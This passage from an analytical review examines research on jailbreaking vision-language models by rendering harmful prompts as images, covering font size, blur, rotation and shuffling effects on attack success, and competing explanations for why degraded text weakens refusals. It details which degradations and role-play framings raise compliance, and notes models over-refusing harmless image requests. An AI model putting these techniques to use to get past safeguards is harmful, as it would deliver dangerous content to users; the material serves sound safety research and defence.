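These figures are high, but each comes from only twelve points, and each point is an average over 1,000 prompts. They are evidence that conditions with a large average distance tend to have low success, but not that distance predicts which individual prompts succeed, since averaging removes the differences between prompts. Font size also affects both distance and success, so anything else that improves steadily with size, such as the number of pixels per letter, would tend to correlate with success too.

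Most of the correlation comes from the two smallest font sizes, 6 and 8 pixels, where the models struggle to read. Without those sizes, the JinaCLIP correlations recalculated from the published averages are +0.21 for GPT-4o, +0.80 for Claude, −0.13 for Mistral and −0.57 for Qwen. With Qwen3-VL-Embedding they are +0.08, +0.46, −0.45 and −0.59, in the same order. These numbers are unstable because there are only ten points and the success rates hardly vary over this range. But the strong negative relationship is gone among readable pictures, and for Claude it has reversed. The embedding distance seems to reflect whether text is legible and to carry little information about whether a model will comply.

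This is to be expected, because the distance depends only on the picture and its text and so is the same whichever model is under attack. At 20 pixels, the average JinaCLIP distance was 1.115, while attack success ranged from 7.7% on GPT-4o to 73.8% on Mistral.

For altered pictures, the correlations were between −0.72 and −0.89 with JinaCLIP and between −0.63 and −0.99 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The paper describes all of them as significant, but the weakest (−0.63, for GPT-4o with Qwen3-VL-Embedding) has a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Both the blog post and the follow-up give the range as −0.72 to −0.99, which excludes this result.

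Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest in the blog post that companies could use the distance to flag risky pictures. But the study measured the distance between a picture and the exact text it showed, which a defender doesn't have. A defender would have to either transcribe the picture, in which case they could check the transcript directly, or compare the picture with a list of known attacks, which the study did not test. The correlation also doesn't show that reducing the distance would raise attack success. Balakrishnan and Mendapara tested that in their follow-up by altering degraded pictures, and they name readability and refusal as the two factors that determine the outcome.

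### Why typed prompts succeed more often on GPT-4o and Claude

Typed prompts succeeded about five times as often as legible pictures on GPT-4o and more than twice as often on Claude. The gap was about 11 points for Mistral and small enough to be noise for Qwen. The FigStep study found that pictures succeeded more often than typed prompts, but it tested plain questions on open models from 2023, and refusal training on typed text is designed to catch plain questions. The SALAD-Bench prompts already contain wording that gets past refusals when typed, so presenting them as pictures helps less.

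GPT-4o and Claude might resist attacks better in pictures than in typed text because they are stricter with requests in images, or because they transcribe the text imperfectly, which weakens the attack. The breakdown by attack type helps distinguish these explanations. Each cell below gives the attack success rate for typed text, then for 20-pixel pictures.

| Attack type (prompts) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
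|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates (582) | 10.1 → 2.2 | 42.8 → 21.0 | 82.8 → 73.7 | 39.3 → 37.5 |
| GCG (229) | 76.4 → 4.9 | 59.4 → 11.4 | 95.6 → 74.7 | 71.6 → 72.9 |
| TAP (125) | 71.2 → 38.4 | 51.2 → 19.2 | 84.0 → 80.0 | 58.4 → 56.8 |
| GPTFuzz (62) | 50.0 → 0.0 | 24.2 → 12.9 | 67.7 → 58.1 | 33.9 → 38.7 |

GCG searches for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes a language model more likely to comply with a request when the string is added to the end. The other methods mostly produce readable prose. The human-written templates are jailbreaks that people shared online. TAP has one language model rewrite a request until another judges that it works, and GPTFuzz makes variations on existing templates.

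GCG prompts make up less than a quarter of the set but account for about 58% of GPT-4o's gap and 39% of Claude's. Transcription errors are most plausible here, because gibberish gives a model no context to guess from. Liang and colleagues found that, like DeepSeek-OCR, other models that read a page in one step rely on context, and their precision was 40% to 60% lower on random text. The loss depends heavily on resolution. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) reports that one version of its document-reading model got 99.7% of scrambled text right at a resolution of 1,288 and 55.4% at 448. Clean 20-pixel type is large, so GPT-4o and Claude may have read the GCG strings quite well.

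A GCG string can fail even when the model reads it perfectly. The search finds text tokens that push a model towards compliance, but a picture of the string reaches the model as visual tokens. Losing the exact text tokens could break the attack even if the model is no more cautious about images than about text. If so, Qwen's equal success rates for typed and pictured GCG prompts would mean that it complies with many of these requests whether or not the string works. The Cisco researchers write that Mistral's GCG results are also similar in both forms, but its success rate fell from 95.6% to 74.7%.

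For the prompts in ordinary prose, transcription errors are a weaker explanation. Bigger letters didn't help, as they should have if GPT-4o and Claude were misreading much of the text at 20 pixels. Closely related models also read clean text very well. *Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) had models transcribe short questions from clear images. GPT-4o-mini got every letter and digit right in 98.8% of the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 98.2%.

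A few wrong characters rarely stop a jailbreak from working. SALAD-Bench randomly erased, inserted, replaced or swapped characters in its typed attack prompts. Success on Mistral-7B fell only from 93.6% to between 89.0% and 92.2%, and on Llama-2-13B swapping characters raised it from 34% to 55%. The paper also describes GCG strings as vulnerable to defences, so character errors probably reduce their success more than these overall figures suggest.

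*The Uncontrolled Variable* provides independent evidence that models from the same two companies are stricter with images. It kept the harmful request as typed text and attached a blank image, so the models had no text to read in the image. Attaching the image reduced harmful answers from 18 to 0 out of 100 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 6 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini, though the second change is not statistically significant. Both models were also among those that refused many more borderline but harmless requests, so they seem to be more cautious about images in general rather than better at recognizing harm.

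At least one Mistral model lacks this caution. Pixtral, an older open model, gave harmful answers to 48% of requests without an image and 81% with a blank image attached. The evidence on Qwen is mixed. Qwen3-VL-8B refused about 30 percentage points more of the borderline harmless requests when an image was attached. That would suggest a large gap between typed requests and requests in pictures for its smaller relative, but the Cisco team found only a small one. In their study of safety neurons, however, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of plain harmful requests when they were typed and 95.1% when they appeared only in a picture, which is consistent with the Cisco result.

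A third possibility is that models write less when they answer from an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and pictured versions of exam questions, maths problems and similar tasks, and found that answers were 5 to 19 times shorter with images. It traced most of the loss in accuracy to skipped reasoning rather than misreading. A judge that looks for any useful information will find less of it in a short answer, so attack success could fall even if models refuse no more often. Shorter answers can't be the whole explanation, however, because Qwen3-VL-4B shows almost no gap in the Cisco results, even though the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B shrank from 618 characters on average to 32.

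The choice of prompts probably widens the gap as well. Li and colleagues kept the SALAD-Bench prompts because they worked as typed text, and some would stop working after almost any change of format. But the Cisco team used the same prompts for all four models, so that choice can't explain why attack success fell so much more for GPT-4o and Claude than for Qwen.

Stricter treatment of images seems the better explanation for the ordinary-prose attacks, while broken strings probably explain more of the GCG results. The Cisco researchers conclude that turning a prompt into a picture gives GPT-4o and Claude an "implicit defense". For GPT-4o, more than half of that defence is against GCG strings optimized for typed text, and it may not hold against attacks designed for images.

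## Making unreadable text readable: does the model refuse or comply?

The judge in the font-size test scored refusals and misreadings the same, so its results show only indirectly which kept a model safe. For *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara took degraded images that had failed as attacks, altered them slightly so that models could read the text, and sorted the remaining failures. Once the text is readable, a model that was safe only by accident should begin to comply, while one whose refusal training covers the request should begin to refuse.

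The experiment used the same four models and judge as the first study. The pictures had 6-pixel type, 8-pixel type, text rotated by 90 degrees, heavy blur, or a combination of blur, noise and low contrast. Each result covers 50 prompts, so a single prompt changes it by two percentage points. In a blog post on the experiment, Cisco reports that the alteration made the text more legible to the models but not to people.

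### Sorting the failures

Balakrishnan and Mendapara put each failed attack into one of three groups: explicit refusals, readability failures and others. The last group consists of misreadings and answers that missed the point. Misreadings are also failures of perception, so those failures are split between the last two groups. The signs of poor reading also differ between models, with counts reported for readability failures in GPT-4o, empty responses in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and misreadings in Mistral-Large-3.

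| Answers out of 50, before → after | Failure to read | Harmful answer | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 6 px | 35 → 10 | 0 → 1 | 15 → 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, heavy blur | 39 → 14 | 0 → 14 | 11 → 22 |
| Mistral-Large-3, 6 px | 23 → 11 | 22 → 29 | 5 → 10 |
| Mistral-Large-3, heavy blur | 20 → 5 | 26 → 36 | 4 → 9 |

Reading failures fell by 25 for both GPT-4o and Claude. Successes rose by one for GPT-4o and by 14 for Claude, the largest gain in the experiment. The degradations were different, so this is not purely a comparison between models.

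How far to trust the sorting depends partly on whether models admit that they can't read something, and recent ones mostly do. *Know When to Zoom* showed seven models five-character codes far too small for them to read and asked whether they could read each one. No model got any code right or claimed to have read more than 14% of them. Results were worse for questions about small objects in photos. When the detail had disappeared, Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude models. Counting only admitted failures would miss these answers.

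A model may also make the opposite error and say it can't tell when it can. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) asked three open models harmless questions about images, with and without an instruction to hold back when unsure. With the instruction, the models declined some questions they had answered without it, although corrupting the image still changed their internal predictions. But GPT-4o probably did have difficulty with text at 6 pixels, since *Hawkeye* found that it needed text 7.2 pixels high.

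### GPT-4o refuses what it can now read

Before the alteration, GPT-4o refused 10 of the 6-pixel pictures, failed to read 35 and gave other answers to 5. Afterwards it refused 28, failed to read 10, gave other answers to 11 and complied with one. Refusals and successes are the clearest signs of what it does with a request it has read, and there were 29 of them:

refused: 28 / 29 = 96.6%

complied: 1 / 29 = 3.4%

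The second figure, 1 in 29, is a conditional attack success rate. The 11 other answers hardly affect it, because none of them was a success. If GPT-4o had read all 11, the rate would be 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The small sample creates more uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for 1 in 29 runs from about 0.1% to 18%.

Making the text readable raised the overall attack success rate against GPT-4o only from 0% to 2%, but it changed why most attacks failed. Most of the model's safety on the original pictures was accidental, because it couldn't read the text, and refusals largely replaced that safety once it could. Cisco concludes that GPT-4o's safety alignment "holds firm once readability is restored". That is fair for 6-pixel type, but the model did worse on rotated text.

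A refusal is also imperfect evidence that the model read the text. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted refusals of typed requests by the reason the model gave: none, a lack of ability, the developer's policy, or the harm in the request. Most of the 16 models usually cited the harm. A refusal that correctly names the harm shows that the model understood at least the gist of the picture. A bare "I can't help with that" could equally result from a few alarming words or a general tendency to refuse requests that contain images. The rise from 10 refusals to 28 is more informative than any single refusal, because reading failures fell at the same time.

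The refusals may also be weaker evidence about jailbreaks than they seem. All 50 prompts had worked on GPT-4o when typed, and many were probably GCG prompts, which made up about half of the successful typed attacks on GPT-4o in the first study. If the GCG strings stopped working when shown as images, GPT-4o was refusing plain harmful requests, which are easier to refuse than a working jailbreak.

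### Claude and Mistral comply more often

After the alteration, Claude's empty responses to heavily blurred pictures fell from 39 to 14, and the success rate rose from 0% to 28%. Of the 36 pictures Claude then answered, 14 (39%) were successes. If Claude misread some of the other 22, it complied with more than 39% of the text it had read. Claude therefore resisted legible text much less than GPT-4o did.

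All of this assumes, as Cisco does, that an empty response means Claude could not read the picture. An empty response can have other causes. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that Claude sometimes returns nothing because it treats its turn as finished, particularly after using a tool. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* explains that the system adds no refusal message when one of the company's safety filters stops an answer, so a blocked answer could also appear as an empty response.

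A filter is unlikely to have caused 39 blanks, though. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters that target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas the largest category in the *Reading Between the Pixels* prompt set is biased and toxic content, at 40%. The filters are also sensitive to material that resembles a jailbreak or disguised text. But a filter that reacted to the wording should have blocked more pictures as the text became readable, and the number of blanks fell by 25. The model's difficulty reading the text better explains that drop, but a log of why each response ended would have been stronger evidence.

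Mistral's results are easier to interpret. The attack success rate rose from 44% to 58% at 6 pixels, as misreadings fell from 23 to 11, and from 52% to 72% under heavy blur, as misreadings fell from 20 to 5. Excluding misreadings, Mistral complied with 74% of the altered 6-pixel pictures and 80% of the altered blurred ones, compared with about 74% of clean, readable pictures in the first study. Better reading can therefore explain the rise without any weakening of Mistral's refusals. Mistral rarely refused these prompts anyway, and poor reading was the main limit on the attacks.

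Even so, some pictures that Mistral stopped misreading did not become successes. Answers that were neither misreadings nor successes rose from 5 to 10 at 6 pixels and from 4 to 9 under heavy blur, and some of these may be new refusals. In some other settings, the alteration lowered Mistral's success rate. Cisco suggests that the altered pictures triggered safety mechanisms that the originals had not. That would happen if a model refused a request only after reading it properly, as GPT-4o did at 6 pixels.

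The falls may also have come from damaged letters or chance. Mistral could already read most 8-pixel text, so an alteration had little to restore at that size and could have damaged some letters. A fall of four points is also only two prompts, which could be chance. Whatever the cause, making a degraded picture more like its text does not reliably make an attack work.

### When refusals fall as well

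After the alteration, Claude refused 19 of the 50 pictures with text rotated by 90 degrees, down from 27. Empty responses fell from 13 to 8, and Claude complied with 11 pictures. If the alteration had affected only legibility, we would most simply expect refusals to stay level or rise as readability failures fell. The net drop in empty responses accounts for at most five of the 11 pictures Claude complied with, so at least six must have come from pictures it had previously refused or answered in some other way.

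GPT-4o's figures support the same conclusion. It refused 28 rotated pictures at first and failed to read 12. With the altered pictures, its readability failures fell by only 5, to 7, but it complied with 8. Cisco considers this the more worrying of the two effects. It argues that the models could already read part of the text and refused, and that altering the picture then disrupted the safety decision itself.

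Some independent evidence suggests that altering an image can itself make attacks more successful. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) added random noise to images sent with typed prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Attack success rose from 50.5% to 57.2% on InternVL2-8B and from 34.8% to 44.1% on MiniGPT-4. It rose less on LLaVA-1.5. Because the prompts were typed, the noise cannot have made them easier to read. But these are older open models, and when the Cisco team added noise to clean pictures of text, success changed by no more than about 3 points on any of its four models.

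Better reading could also explain the fall in refusals. A model that can read only part of a jailbreak prompt may refuse because of the harmful words, then comply when it can also read the wording meant to get past a refusal. In that case, the alteration lowers refusals only by making the text easier to read.

The first study's results allow a rough check. On Claude, clean pictures succeeded about 39% as often as typed prompts (18.2% against 46.6%), and on GPT-4o about 18% as often (6.5% against 35.6%). If nearly every prompt that works as a clean picture also works when typed, these are the shares of the typed successes that should still work as clean pictures. Success after the alteration was close to these shares or below them:

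| Model and picture | Successes among pictures not counted as unread | Expected from clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, heavy blur | 14 of 36 (39%) | 39% |
| Claude, rotated 90° | 11 of 42 (26%) | 39% |
| GPT-4o, rotated 90° | 8 of 43 (19%) | 18% |
| GPT-4o, 6 px | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 18% |

Restored legibility would therefore be enough to produce the successes on rotated text, even if refusals didn't weaken. The check can't rule out Cisco's explanation, because the 50 prompts may differ from the other prompts that worked when typed. For example, if the 50 succeeded unusually rarely as clean pictures, the alteration must have done more than restore legibility. GPT-4o's low success rate at 6 pixels suggests this may have happened, although that text may still have been hard to read in full.

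The alteration may have made models more likely both to read a request and to comply after reading it, and the success rate doesn't separate the two effects. Sending the same 50 prompts as clean, unaltered pictures would measure how often models comply when the text is legible. Applying a similar alteration to clean pictures would show how it affects refusal when the text is already easy to read.

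### How the choice of prompts affects the rates

Balakrishnan and Mendapara chose prompts that succeeded on both GPT-4o and Claude when typed but failed on both as degraded pictures. They wanted to study attacks that had been blocked by being in a picture, using images that a text-reading filter would also struggle with. The choice suits that purpose, but it guarantees a starting success rate of 0% for both models, so the zeros do not measure how safe either model is with degraded pictures.

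The later rates are also for selected jailbreaks, not ordinary harmful requests. Mistral's results show how much the selection matters, because they played no part in it. At 6 pixels, Mistral complied with 44% of the selected prompts before any alteration, compared with 15% of the full set of 1,000. Under heavy blur, the rates were 52% and 27%. Prompts that get past two stricter models are evidently much more likely than average to work on Mistral too. A plain harmful request would probably succeed with Claude less often than the 28% measured for the selected jailbreaks.

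Some prompts selected because they failed will also probably seem to improve on another try even if they aren't altered, since the same model may answer the same prompt differently. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gave each of 876 typed harmful requests to four small open models 20 times, varying the randomness of their answers. Each answer was judged a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the verdict was not always the same. With randomness set to zero, it still varied for 5% to 12%, partly because the judging was inconsistent.

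The possibility of chance successes matters most for 8-pixel type, where success rose by 10 points on GPT-4o (five prompts) and 8 on Claude (four prompts). Claude had complied with 10.5% of unaltered 8-pixel pictures in the full set, so a second try at the original pictures might also have produced a few successes. Chance is unlikely to explain Claude's 14 successes under heavy blur, because Claude had complied with only 0.7% of such pictures in the full set.

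## Text the model can read but does not treat as harmful

The estimates in the last two sections mostly assumed that letter size doesn't affect how often a model complies with requests it can read. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) contradicts that assumption. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of 770 harmful requests in sharp letters, but with 43% of the same requests in small letters, most of which it could read.

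### Three ranges of resolution

Song and colleagues took harmful queries from three public collections, removed near-duplicates and put the rest into the same role-play framing, because models usually refuse such queries when asked plainly. They rendered the resulting 770 prompts as images in 9-point Helvetica, cropped to the text, at nine resolutions from 15 to 300 dots per inch (DPI), for a total of 6,930 images. In a separate test of how well each model could read the images, they asked it to transcribe them. Three language models judged whether the answers were unsafe, and a person settled the 4.1% of cases where the judges disagreed.

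A point is 1/72 of an inch, so resolution converts to letter size as follows:

font size in pixels = points × DPI / 72

Nine-point type is 7.5 pixels high at 60 DPI and 37.5 pixels high at 300 DPI. Each cell below gives the percentage of characters the model transcribed correctly, then the attack success rate. Both Qwen models are versions that reason in writing before they answer.

| Letter size (resolution) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
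|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 px (30 DPI) | 53.6 / 0.3 | 69.3 / 31.8 | 58.1 / 35.2 | 54.0 / 24.7 |
| 5.6 px (45 DPI) | 92.3 / 30.1 | 79.6 / 31.7 | 92.4 / 67.4 | 90.5 / 77.3 |
| 7.5 px (60 DPI) | 92.0 / 42.9 | 84.9 / 32.5 | 95.4 / 66.0 | 96.0 / 86.2 |
| 11.3 px (90 DPI) | 94.5 / 36.1 | 92.2 / 12.7 | 96.5 / 66.9 | 97.8 / 85.5 |
| 15 px (120 DPI) | 97.1 / 11.4 | 95.6 / 12.1 | 98.1 / 50.9 | 98.8 / 80.9 |
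| 18.8 px (150 DPI) | 99.3 / 0.1 | 99.2 / 4.9 | 99.2 / 37.1 | 99.4 / 67.0 |
| 37.5 px (300 DPI) | 99.4 / 0.0 | 99.3 / 2.1 | 99.4 / 35.1 | 99.8 / 46.4 |
| Typed text | – / 0.0 | – / 12.7 | – / 31.4 | – / 36.7 |

Song and colleagues divide the results into three ranges of resolution. Up to 30 DPI, the model cannot read the request, so its safety is accidental. From 45 to 150 DPI, it reads most of the text and often complies. From 200 DPI upwards, it reads nearly everything and refuses.

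Accidental safety can't account for Claude's curve under the decomposition in the first section, because the rate at which Claude complied with pictures it had read changed with the size of the letters. At 7.5 pixels it complied with 42.9% of all the pictures, and so with at least that share of the ones it read. At 37.5 pixels it read almost every character and complied with none.

The boundaries between the ranges are less clear than the description suggests. Six of the ten models tested, including GPT-4.1 and both Qwens in the table, already complied with about a quarter or more of the pictures at 30 DPI, where they were supposed to be unable to read the text. Only four models fell below 5% on the sharpest pictures: GPT-4.1, Doubao Seed 1.6 from ByteDance, and the two Claude models. The other six still complied with 35% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from a peak of 57.5% to 48.1%, and Intern-S1,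 an open model, from 95.0% to 90.0%, which is closer to a plateau than a hump. Lowering the resolution can't remove many refusals from a model that rarely refuses these prompts.

The role-play framing also greatly increases compliance. Without it, Qwen3-VL complied with none of the typed requests, 3.1% of the sharp pictures and 11.7% of the small-print ones. With it, those rates rose to 31.4%, 35.1% and 67.4%. Doubao's rate on small print rose from 9.2% to 47.1%. Song and colleagues call the weakness intrinsic to the models because some of it remains without the framing, but the remaining effect is six to nine percentage points, and about nine in ten small-print requests without the framing still failed. The low rate for sharp pictures without the framing agrees with the neuron study by Li and colleagues, in which Qwen3-VL-32B refused 97.6% of harmful requests shown as clear pictures of text.

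Song and colleagues also tried other ways of making text hard to read. Blur raised the success rate from 3.5% to 46.9% on Doubao and from 8.1% to 64.9% on Qwen3-VL, while noise, distortion and three similar alterations produced rates between 9.5% and 17.8%. The 8.1% baseline is puzzling because Qwen3-VL complied with 35.1% of sharp pictures in the main test. The two tests probably used different prompts or versions. If 35.1% is the right comparison, blur less than doubled the rate and the other alterations may have lowered it. The results for Chinese prompts are easier to interpret. Compared with sharp print, small print raised the success rate by 21 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 27 for Qwen3-VL.

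### Does the model recognize the harm too late?

Song and colleagues explain the middle range with what they call cognitive overload. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each refining the previous layer's output. They argue that when the letters are sharp, the early layers can already represent what the text means, including that it is harmful, but when the letters are degraded, those layers are still processing the words. The model then represents the harm only in later layers, after those that normally determine whether it refuses. They compare this to a pun that a listener has to sound out before getting the second meaning.

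The comparison with human effort is loose, because a model performs the same amount of computation on a visual token whether the letters in it are sharp or smudged, so it can't literally run short of attention for safety. But useful information could become available at different layers, and Song and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether the content is harmful. They trained one for each layer on 120 harmful and 120 harmless typed texts, holding back a fifth of them for testing, and then applied the probes to pictures without further training. The probes classified sharp pictures as harmful from the early layers. Pictures in the middle range looked like harmless text in the early layers and separated from it only in the deeper ones.

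This is evidence that there is a delay, but not that the delay causes the compliance. The paper also says the probes read the model's state at the last token of its *response*. If so, that state would reflect what the model had just written as well as the picture, and would naturally differ between a refusal and a compliant answer.

Sharp pictures are larger and produce more visual tokens, which might give the model more to work with. In a second experiment, Song and colleagues therefore padded the small-print pictures with blank space until they had as many tokens as the sharp ones, about eight times the original number for Qwen3-VL. The success rate on Qwen3-VL rose only from 67.4% to 69.4%, while sharp pictures with the same number of tokens gave 35.1%. On Doubao, the rate fell only from 47.1% to 42.1%, compared with 4.7% for sharp pictures.

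Song and colleagues say this "conclusively proves" that the effect comes from how hard the content is to decode. It does rule out the total number of tokens as the cause, at least for these two models. But blank space adds tokens only around the text, so each token within the text still holds as many letters as before. By the earlier estimate, each of Qwen's visual tokens holds about 54 characters of 5.6-pixel type and only one or two of 37.5-pixel type. Lost detail and crowded tokens could each produce the effect. Enlarging the small-print pictures without adding detail would separate the two explanations, because the letters would spread over more tokens but stay as blurred.

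The bigger problem for the account is its premise that refusal is determined in a model's early layers. Song and colleagues take this from earlier research, but newer measurements suggest otherwise. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) tracked an internal refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B and found that it normally peaks in the late layers. If refusal happens late, a delay in registering harm need not prevent it. The delay might still matter if the refusal signal needs several layers to build up, but to test this, the probes would have to measure the delay against the layer where refusal begins.

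The two Qwen models in the table are also hard for the account to explain. They write out their reasoning before they answer, passing through every layer again for each word, so they have many chances to detect a harm they missed at first. Yet Qwen3-VL-32B complied with 86.2% of the pictures at its peak, more than any other model except Intern-S1.

Giving a model more to look at doesn't seem to overwhelm it either. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that busy images distract models from harm. They kept the harmful content of a composite picture fixed and varied the number of different distracting images around it from one to nine. The jailbreak success rate stayed at about 46% on Gemma-3-4B and rose from 18.5% to 22.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B, a difference well within chance. The harmful text was equally visible throughout, so the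 experiment doesn't test small print, but it is evidence against a general shortage of attention.

### Transcribe, judge, then answer

The remedy that Song and colleagues propose follows from their account. An added instruction tells the model to transcribe the picture, then judge whether the transcript is harmful, and only then answer or refuse. They write the process as

P(R, S, T | I) = P(T | I) × P(S | T) × P(R | S, T)

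where I is the picture, T the transcript, S the safety judgment and R the response. The safety judgment depends on the transcript alone, so the quality of the picture can affect it only through errors in the transcript.

On small print, this reduced Qwen3-VL's attack success rate from 67.4% to about 4%. The other models tested also improved, to about the same results they had on sharp pictures. GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 and Qwen3-VL followed the three steps every time. The main drawback is that answers became 102% longer on average, so a provider would generate about twice as much text for each image. This would add substantial expense, as well as delay, for a service that reads millions of documents.

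With the instruction, none of the three models refused any of 300 harmless questions about text in images, and all three answered more accurately. Qwen3-VL's score for similarity to the correct answer rose from 0.39 to 0.55, and GPT-4.1's from 0.21 to 0.36. The improvement fits the finding in *VLMs Read Aloud* that a model often answers better from its own transcript than from the picture. But Song and colleagues had screened the questions to exclude anything dangerous, so the test doesn't show how the instruction would affect borderline requests, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose, where a deliberate safety check is most likely to produce a mistaken refusal.

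The three steps are also less separate in practice than in the formula. The model carries them all out in one response with the picture still in view, so the picture can still influence the judgment and the answer. A provider could separate the steps by discarding the picture after the transcription. Either way, the provider would have to add the instruction itself, because a user attempting a jailbreak has no reason to include a safety check in the typed prompt.

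The remedy's success is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it first appears, because the remedy changes two things at once. The model transcribes the text and is also explicitly reminded to look for harm. The reminder alone might have prevented many of the harmful answers, and Song and colleagues could have checked this by testing each change separately. Even if transcription is responsible for the improvement, it turns the request into ordinary text, the form in which refusal training is strongest. That would help whether the original failure came from a delay or from training that never covered pictures like these.

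### Understanding that outlasts refusal

*Why does weak-OOD help?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation based on training. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution and describes input unlike the examples a model learned from. In tests of three published attacks that alter harmful images, mild alteration made each attack more successful against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Doubao, while stronger alteration made it less successful. One of the attacks shuffles pieces of the image, and its success rate on GPT-4o was 47.5% without shuffling, 60.5% with the mildest shuffling and 38.0% with the heaviest. This curve has the same shape as the one for resolution.

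They attribute it to a difference in scale between two stages of training. In the first stage, a model sees billions of images with accompanying text. Some of these images contain text in odd fonts, at odd angles or in bad photographs, so the model learns to understand text under many conditions. Safety training uses far fewer examples and concentrates on known kinds of attack. The result is a visual form of mismatched generalization, in which the model understands a request in a mildly altered image but has not learned to refuse it. When the image is altered more strongly, the model no longer understands the request, and attacks succeed less often.

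Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4o-mini with images and questions from a public safety benchmark. In one run they asked the model to label each image and its question as harmful or harmless. In another they presented the same material as an ordinary request and counted explicit refusals. They repeated both runs with four increasing levels of shuffling.

| GPT-4o-mini (%) | Not shuffled | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
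|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 38.8 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 35.9 | 34.0 |
| Refused | 84.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 63.1 |

Over the full range of shuffling, recognition of harm fell by 5 points, while refusals fell by 21. The first level of shuffling lowered refusals by 11 points and recognition by only about one. This appears to be what the account predicts.

The baseline makes the comparison harder to interpret, however. Even without shuffling, the model refused 84% of the requests but labelled only 39% of them harmful, so it must have refused many that it would have called harmless. Its refusals are evidently triggered by something other than the judgment that the labelling task measures. Relative to these baselines, recognition fell by 12% and refusals by 25%, which is a twofold difference instead of a fourfold one. The typed question was also malicious and stayed the same throughout,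 which would have helped the model recognize harm however scrambled the image was.

Fewer refusals also need not mean more harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini's refusals kept falling up to the heaviest shuffling, but at that level the attack on GPT-4o succeeded less often than it had at the start. If the two models behave alike, confused answers replaced many of the refusals lost at the higher levels. Counting refusals, successful attacks and failures to follow the request separately, as Ren and colleagues did, would have shown how many.

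Zhou and colleagues looked for the same gap inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 100 requests that the model had refused. To measure how well the model still perceived the intent, they compared its internal state before and after shuffling. To measure refusal, they calculated how closely its state resembled 50 words typical of refusals. The refusal measure dropped sharply after mild shuffling, while the intent measure declined gradually. But the intent measure only tracks how much the model's state changed, and a state can stay similar without representing malice. The paper's theory also contradicts its measurements. The theory places harmfulness at the end of the whole input and refusal at the end of the user's instruction, while the measurements do the reverse. *HARC* (2026), a study of text models, describes earlier research in a way that matches the measurements, so the error is probably in the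 theory section.

Other work does support the broader claim that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that a probe could tell harmful from harmless prompts in language models even before they were trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions had a stronger refusal signal that was more specific to harmful prompts, so models seem to learn what is harmful before they learn to refuse it. *V-DEAL* (2026) found that when models were shown harmful videos with a harmless typed question, their refusal signal was stronger than for harmless material but usually weaker than for harmful text. Models can also refuse when the request is harmless. When Gupta and Chakraborty suppressed the refusal signal in models that had declined harmless questions about images, the models went back to answering from what they saw.

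The evidence is mixed on whether safety training covers pictures of text in general. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that moving whole harmful instructions into images raised attack success by an average of 4 to 9 points in three open models. *MMJailBench* (2026) found that instructions in images succeeded less often than typed ones, at 40.6% compared with 50.7%. Song and colleagues found that sharp pictures of text succeeded less often than typed text on GPT-4.1 and Doubao, and about equally often on Claude and Qwen3-VL-235B. Refusal training in these models seems to extend to clear pictures of text. If Zhou and colleagues are right, the remaining gap is text that looks unusual.

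### What would tell the explanations apart

Both explanations predict that attack success rises and then falls as an image gets worse, so more curves of that shape won't show which is correct. Varying reading difficulty and familiarity separately could distinguish them. If late recognition is the cause, hard-to-read text should weaken refusals even when the model has often seen such text in safety training. Missing coverage would mean that easily readable text also weakens refusals when its appearance is unfamiliar.

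Two results bear on the second prediction. Zhou and colleagues used their account to design a new attack that changes the look of text while keeping it readable. Against GPT-4.1, it succeeded on 74.5% of requests from a standard benchmark, compared with 24.5% for FigStep. This favours missing coverage as the explanation, provided the altered text was easy to read, which they did not measure. Song and colleagues report a result that points the other way. Against Doubao, pictures with adversarial typography at their highest resolution succeeded only 3.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for small print. The two studies used different pictures, prompts and models, so neither result is decisive.

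Song and colleagues believe they have ruled out unfamiliarity as the explanation. They plotted Qwen3-VL-32B's internal representations of pictures at different resolutions using t-SNE, a method that flattens high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional map. Small-print pictures were mixed in with sharp ones, while illegible pictures lay apart. This shows that the model treats small print as normal input. But Zhou and colleagues also expect that, because they hold that a mildly altered image is familiar from general training. They claim that it lies outside the much smaller safety training, which a map of the model's general representations can't test. t-SNE also distorts distances, so its maps are poor evidence that two groups are the same.

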